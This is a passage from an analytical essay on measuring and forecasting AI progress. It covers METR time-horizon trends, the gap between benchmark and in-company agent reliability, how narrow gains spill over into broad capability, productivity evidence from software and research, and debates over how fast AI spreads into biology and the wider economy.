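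If horizons in software and computer use both double every four months, a hundredfold gap between them is 6.6 doublings, so computer use stays a little over two years behind software. Driving would fall further behind, because software's horizon would double five times for each doubling in driving.

Language models were very poor at using computers in 2025. According to Epoch AI, people complete about 73% of the simple computer tasks in the OSWorld benchmark, with a median time of 112 seconds. The best systems completed a little over 40%. Models that could do programming tasks that take people an hour therefore failed most computer tasks that take people about two minutes. They also did some things far faster than people, such as finding facts in texts that would take most people days to read. The OSWorld scores predate every model released in 2026, so they are a poor guide to current computer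 use.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated tracker, relies on the 2025 study for other fields. Its own task suite combines software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so its headline figure does not show whether models are better at one of these than the others. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

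Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing scale of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. If so, equal doubling times in two fields do not prove equal progress, even when both fields are measured in the same unit.

### Measurements above 16 hours

METR fits a curve to a model's success rates on tasks of different lengths and takes the length at which the curve crosses 50% as the model's horizon. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the crossing is near or beyond the end of the data, and a few results can move it a long way. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the suite has few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long people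 would need for them.

Choices in the analysis also matter more for the longest time horizons. In March, METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. METR now warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

METR published results from a suite of much longer tasks on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra had put only a 20% chance on the best horizon exceeding about 40 hours, roughly a working week, by the end of 2026,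 so progress on these tasks has been near the fast end of what she expected.

### The same models at work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares benchmark horizons with data from inside two AI companies. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. An extrapolation from benchmarks gives horizons 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

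Part of that gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to a task. Naam notes that someone who knows the work might be up to ten times faster, and a tenfold correction would reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold.

Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predict. But OpenAI reports rapid gains on longer tasks. The first two rows of the table give OpenAI's success rates for agents working without human help. The other two rows come from drawing a logistic curve through those rates, with each range placed at its midpoint on a doubling scale.

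| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

On this rough calculation, the 50% horizon doubled every five months, fairly close to the benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon would take about a year and a half to double. Two points per month are too few for precise values, and the 80% figures extrapolate well below two hours. Still, the difference may explain why people can look at the same company and disagree about its pace. Agents have started to complete long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. On METR's benchmark, by contrast, the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends.

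### Narrow gains and broad ones

Much of the measured acceleration is in work that a computer can check. Epoch AI found faster progress on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It did not find the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning problems that it ran without external tools. However, it had only about a year of earlier WeirdML V2 data for comparison.

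METR's finding about Anthropic has the same limit. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models now improve at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR warns that the index behind this estimate measures easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. Outsiders cannot judge by how much, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

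Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing narrow capabilities, which drive the feedback loop, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Better algorithms improve both. The passthrough is the percentage gain in broad capability from a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency.

The growth rate of broad capability is the passthrough multiplied by the growth rate of efficiency, so broad capability accelerates only if the growth rate of efficiency rises by a larger factor than the passthrough shrinks. If each doubling of efficiency raises its own growth rate by 15% but the passthrough falls by 20%, broad capability grows at 1.15 × 0.8 = 0.92 times its previous rate, so its growth slows even though algorithms improve ever faster.

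The next table continues this invented example, which corresponds to a total loop strength of 1.2. Growth rates start at 1.

| Doublings of efficiency | Growth rate of efficiency | Broad growth if the passthrough falls 10% per doubling | Broad growth if it falls 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.07 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.18 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 1.39 | 0.43 |

The threshold is a fall of about 13% per doubling. A laboratory that tracked only its algorithms would see the same fourfold acceleration in both cases.

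Cunningham and colleagues give a reason to expect some decline. Training on more compute might be enough for AI to beat people at optimising algorithms, since computers already do so at many well-defined optimisation tasks, but other practical skills may need data that nobody has collected. In the growth spurts described earlier, by contrast, progress in the algorithms themselves stops accelerating. They also acknowledge that the division into narrow and broad is too simple. Faster progress on checkable tasks would include much of mathematics and most kinds of coding, which have economic value of their own.

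### Evidence of spillover

Researchers could test whether progress on checkable tasks spreads by comparing gains on those tasks with gains on tasks that need expert judgement, across several generations of models. If a given gain on checkable tasks keeps bringing the same gain on judgement tasks, the passthrough is not weakening. A single generation that does worse on judgement tasks shows only a difference in level.

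Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports on tests METR ran in November. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR describes evaluations designed by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. This is some evidence of spillover, but verbal grades don't give a doubling time to compare with 3.6 months. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

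OpenAI's breakdown of its own research does not divide clearly into checkable and uncheckable work. Its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code for running models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives the rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure.

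Code did not do better than communication, even though it is easier to check, so ease of checking is not all that matters. A message to colleagues is usually a smaller job than a change to a large software system, and it may not have to meet as high a standard. No one could estimate a passthrough from OpenAI's success rates unless the company published them by category, for tasks of equal length, over many months.

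### From code to finished software

Software developers adopted AI early, so their output is the best available test of how quickly AI capability turns into products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. If both increases apply to the same developers, 1% more coding came with about 0.25% more releases.

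Some of the loss comes from bottlenecks, as in a laboratory where AI shortens the thinking but not the wait for an experiment. Developers still have to decide what to build, review the code and support the people who use it. Downloads also depend on demand, and users do not have 30% more time for new programs just because developers released 30% more of them.

He and colleagues studied a company with a mandate to double output and found that pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) rose to 2.09 times the baseline. This count doesn't show whether customers received twice as much, and engineers with a target to meet can raise it by splitting their work into smaller changes.

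In research, too, collective progress speeds up less than individual work. In informal polls at Anthropic in October, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, while the company's capability index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because a faster individual does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

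OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. A team of ten that would give up four people to keep the agents values them as much as a 67% increase in staff, from six to ten. That is a gain of about 1.67 times, well below 12-fold and close to the gains of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers reported in METR's survey.

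### Decades of biology in a few years

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for fast gains outside software in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He argued that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. In his account, much past progress came from a few broadly useful tools, such as gene editing and cheap sequencing. Small groups of talented researchers made many of these discoveries, sometimes years after the necessary knowledge existed. He concluded that a large supply of AI researchers who can direct experiments could find such tools perhaps ten times as often.

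Amodei did not predict a hundredfold speed-up because he expected physical experiments, missing data and human institutions to slow progress. He argued that clinical trials take so long partly because most drugs have weak effects, and that more effective drugs would need shorter trials. According to Infobae, he has recently called for AI developers to slow down.

If physical work takes more than 10% of a project's original time, faster thinking alone cannot make the whole project ten times faster, however good the AI is. The cases from laboratory science show large gains in search and design, and much smaller ones over whole projects. Insilico's drug, for example, took about 18 months to find but has already spent far longer in human trials. Anthropic's enzyme search took less than a day and is the closest example of AI looking for a new biological tool, but nobody yet knows what the enzyme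 does.

These cases cannot refute Amodei, because his forecast concerns AI systems more capable than today's. They do show that his argument lacks evidence for much shorter drug trials, which would have to provide most of the time saved in medicine. No AI-designed drug has yet worked well enough to allow such short trials.

### Diffusion at the speed of institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators or managers demand proof of safety. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of products that use them, and both from the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and production lines around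 them.

Kapoor's view of capability has changed little. When asked about METR's November results, he welcomed the more creative evaluations and said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* argues that large American companies will not let AI work unsupervised just because a model sets a new record on METR's chart. OpenAI's low 80% horizon suggests that some of this caution is reasonable.

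Coding has increased without a rise in downloads, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. The same pattern would appear in the early years of a much faster transition, so it does not show whether the lag is two years or twenty.

Their account fits AI companies poorly. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of inference a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. These researchers build the tools they use, can often test the results within hours, and don't need a regulator's permission to change how they work. The core feedback loop in AI research requires adoption at only a few such companies. Slow diffusion elsewhere could reduce the revenue that pays for more chips, but it would not prevent those companies from using each new model to improve the next.
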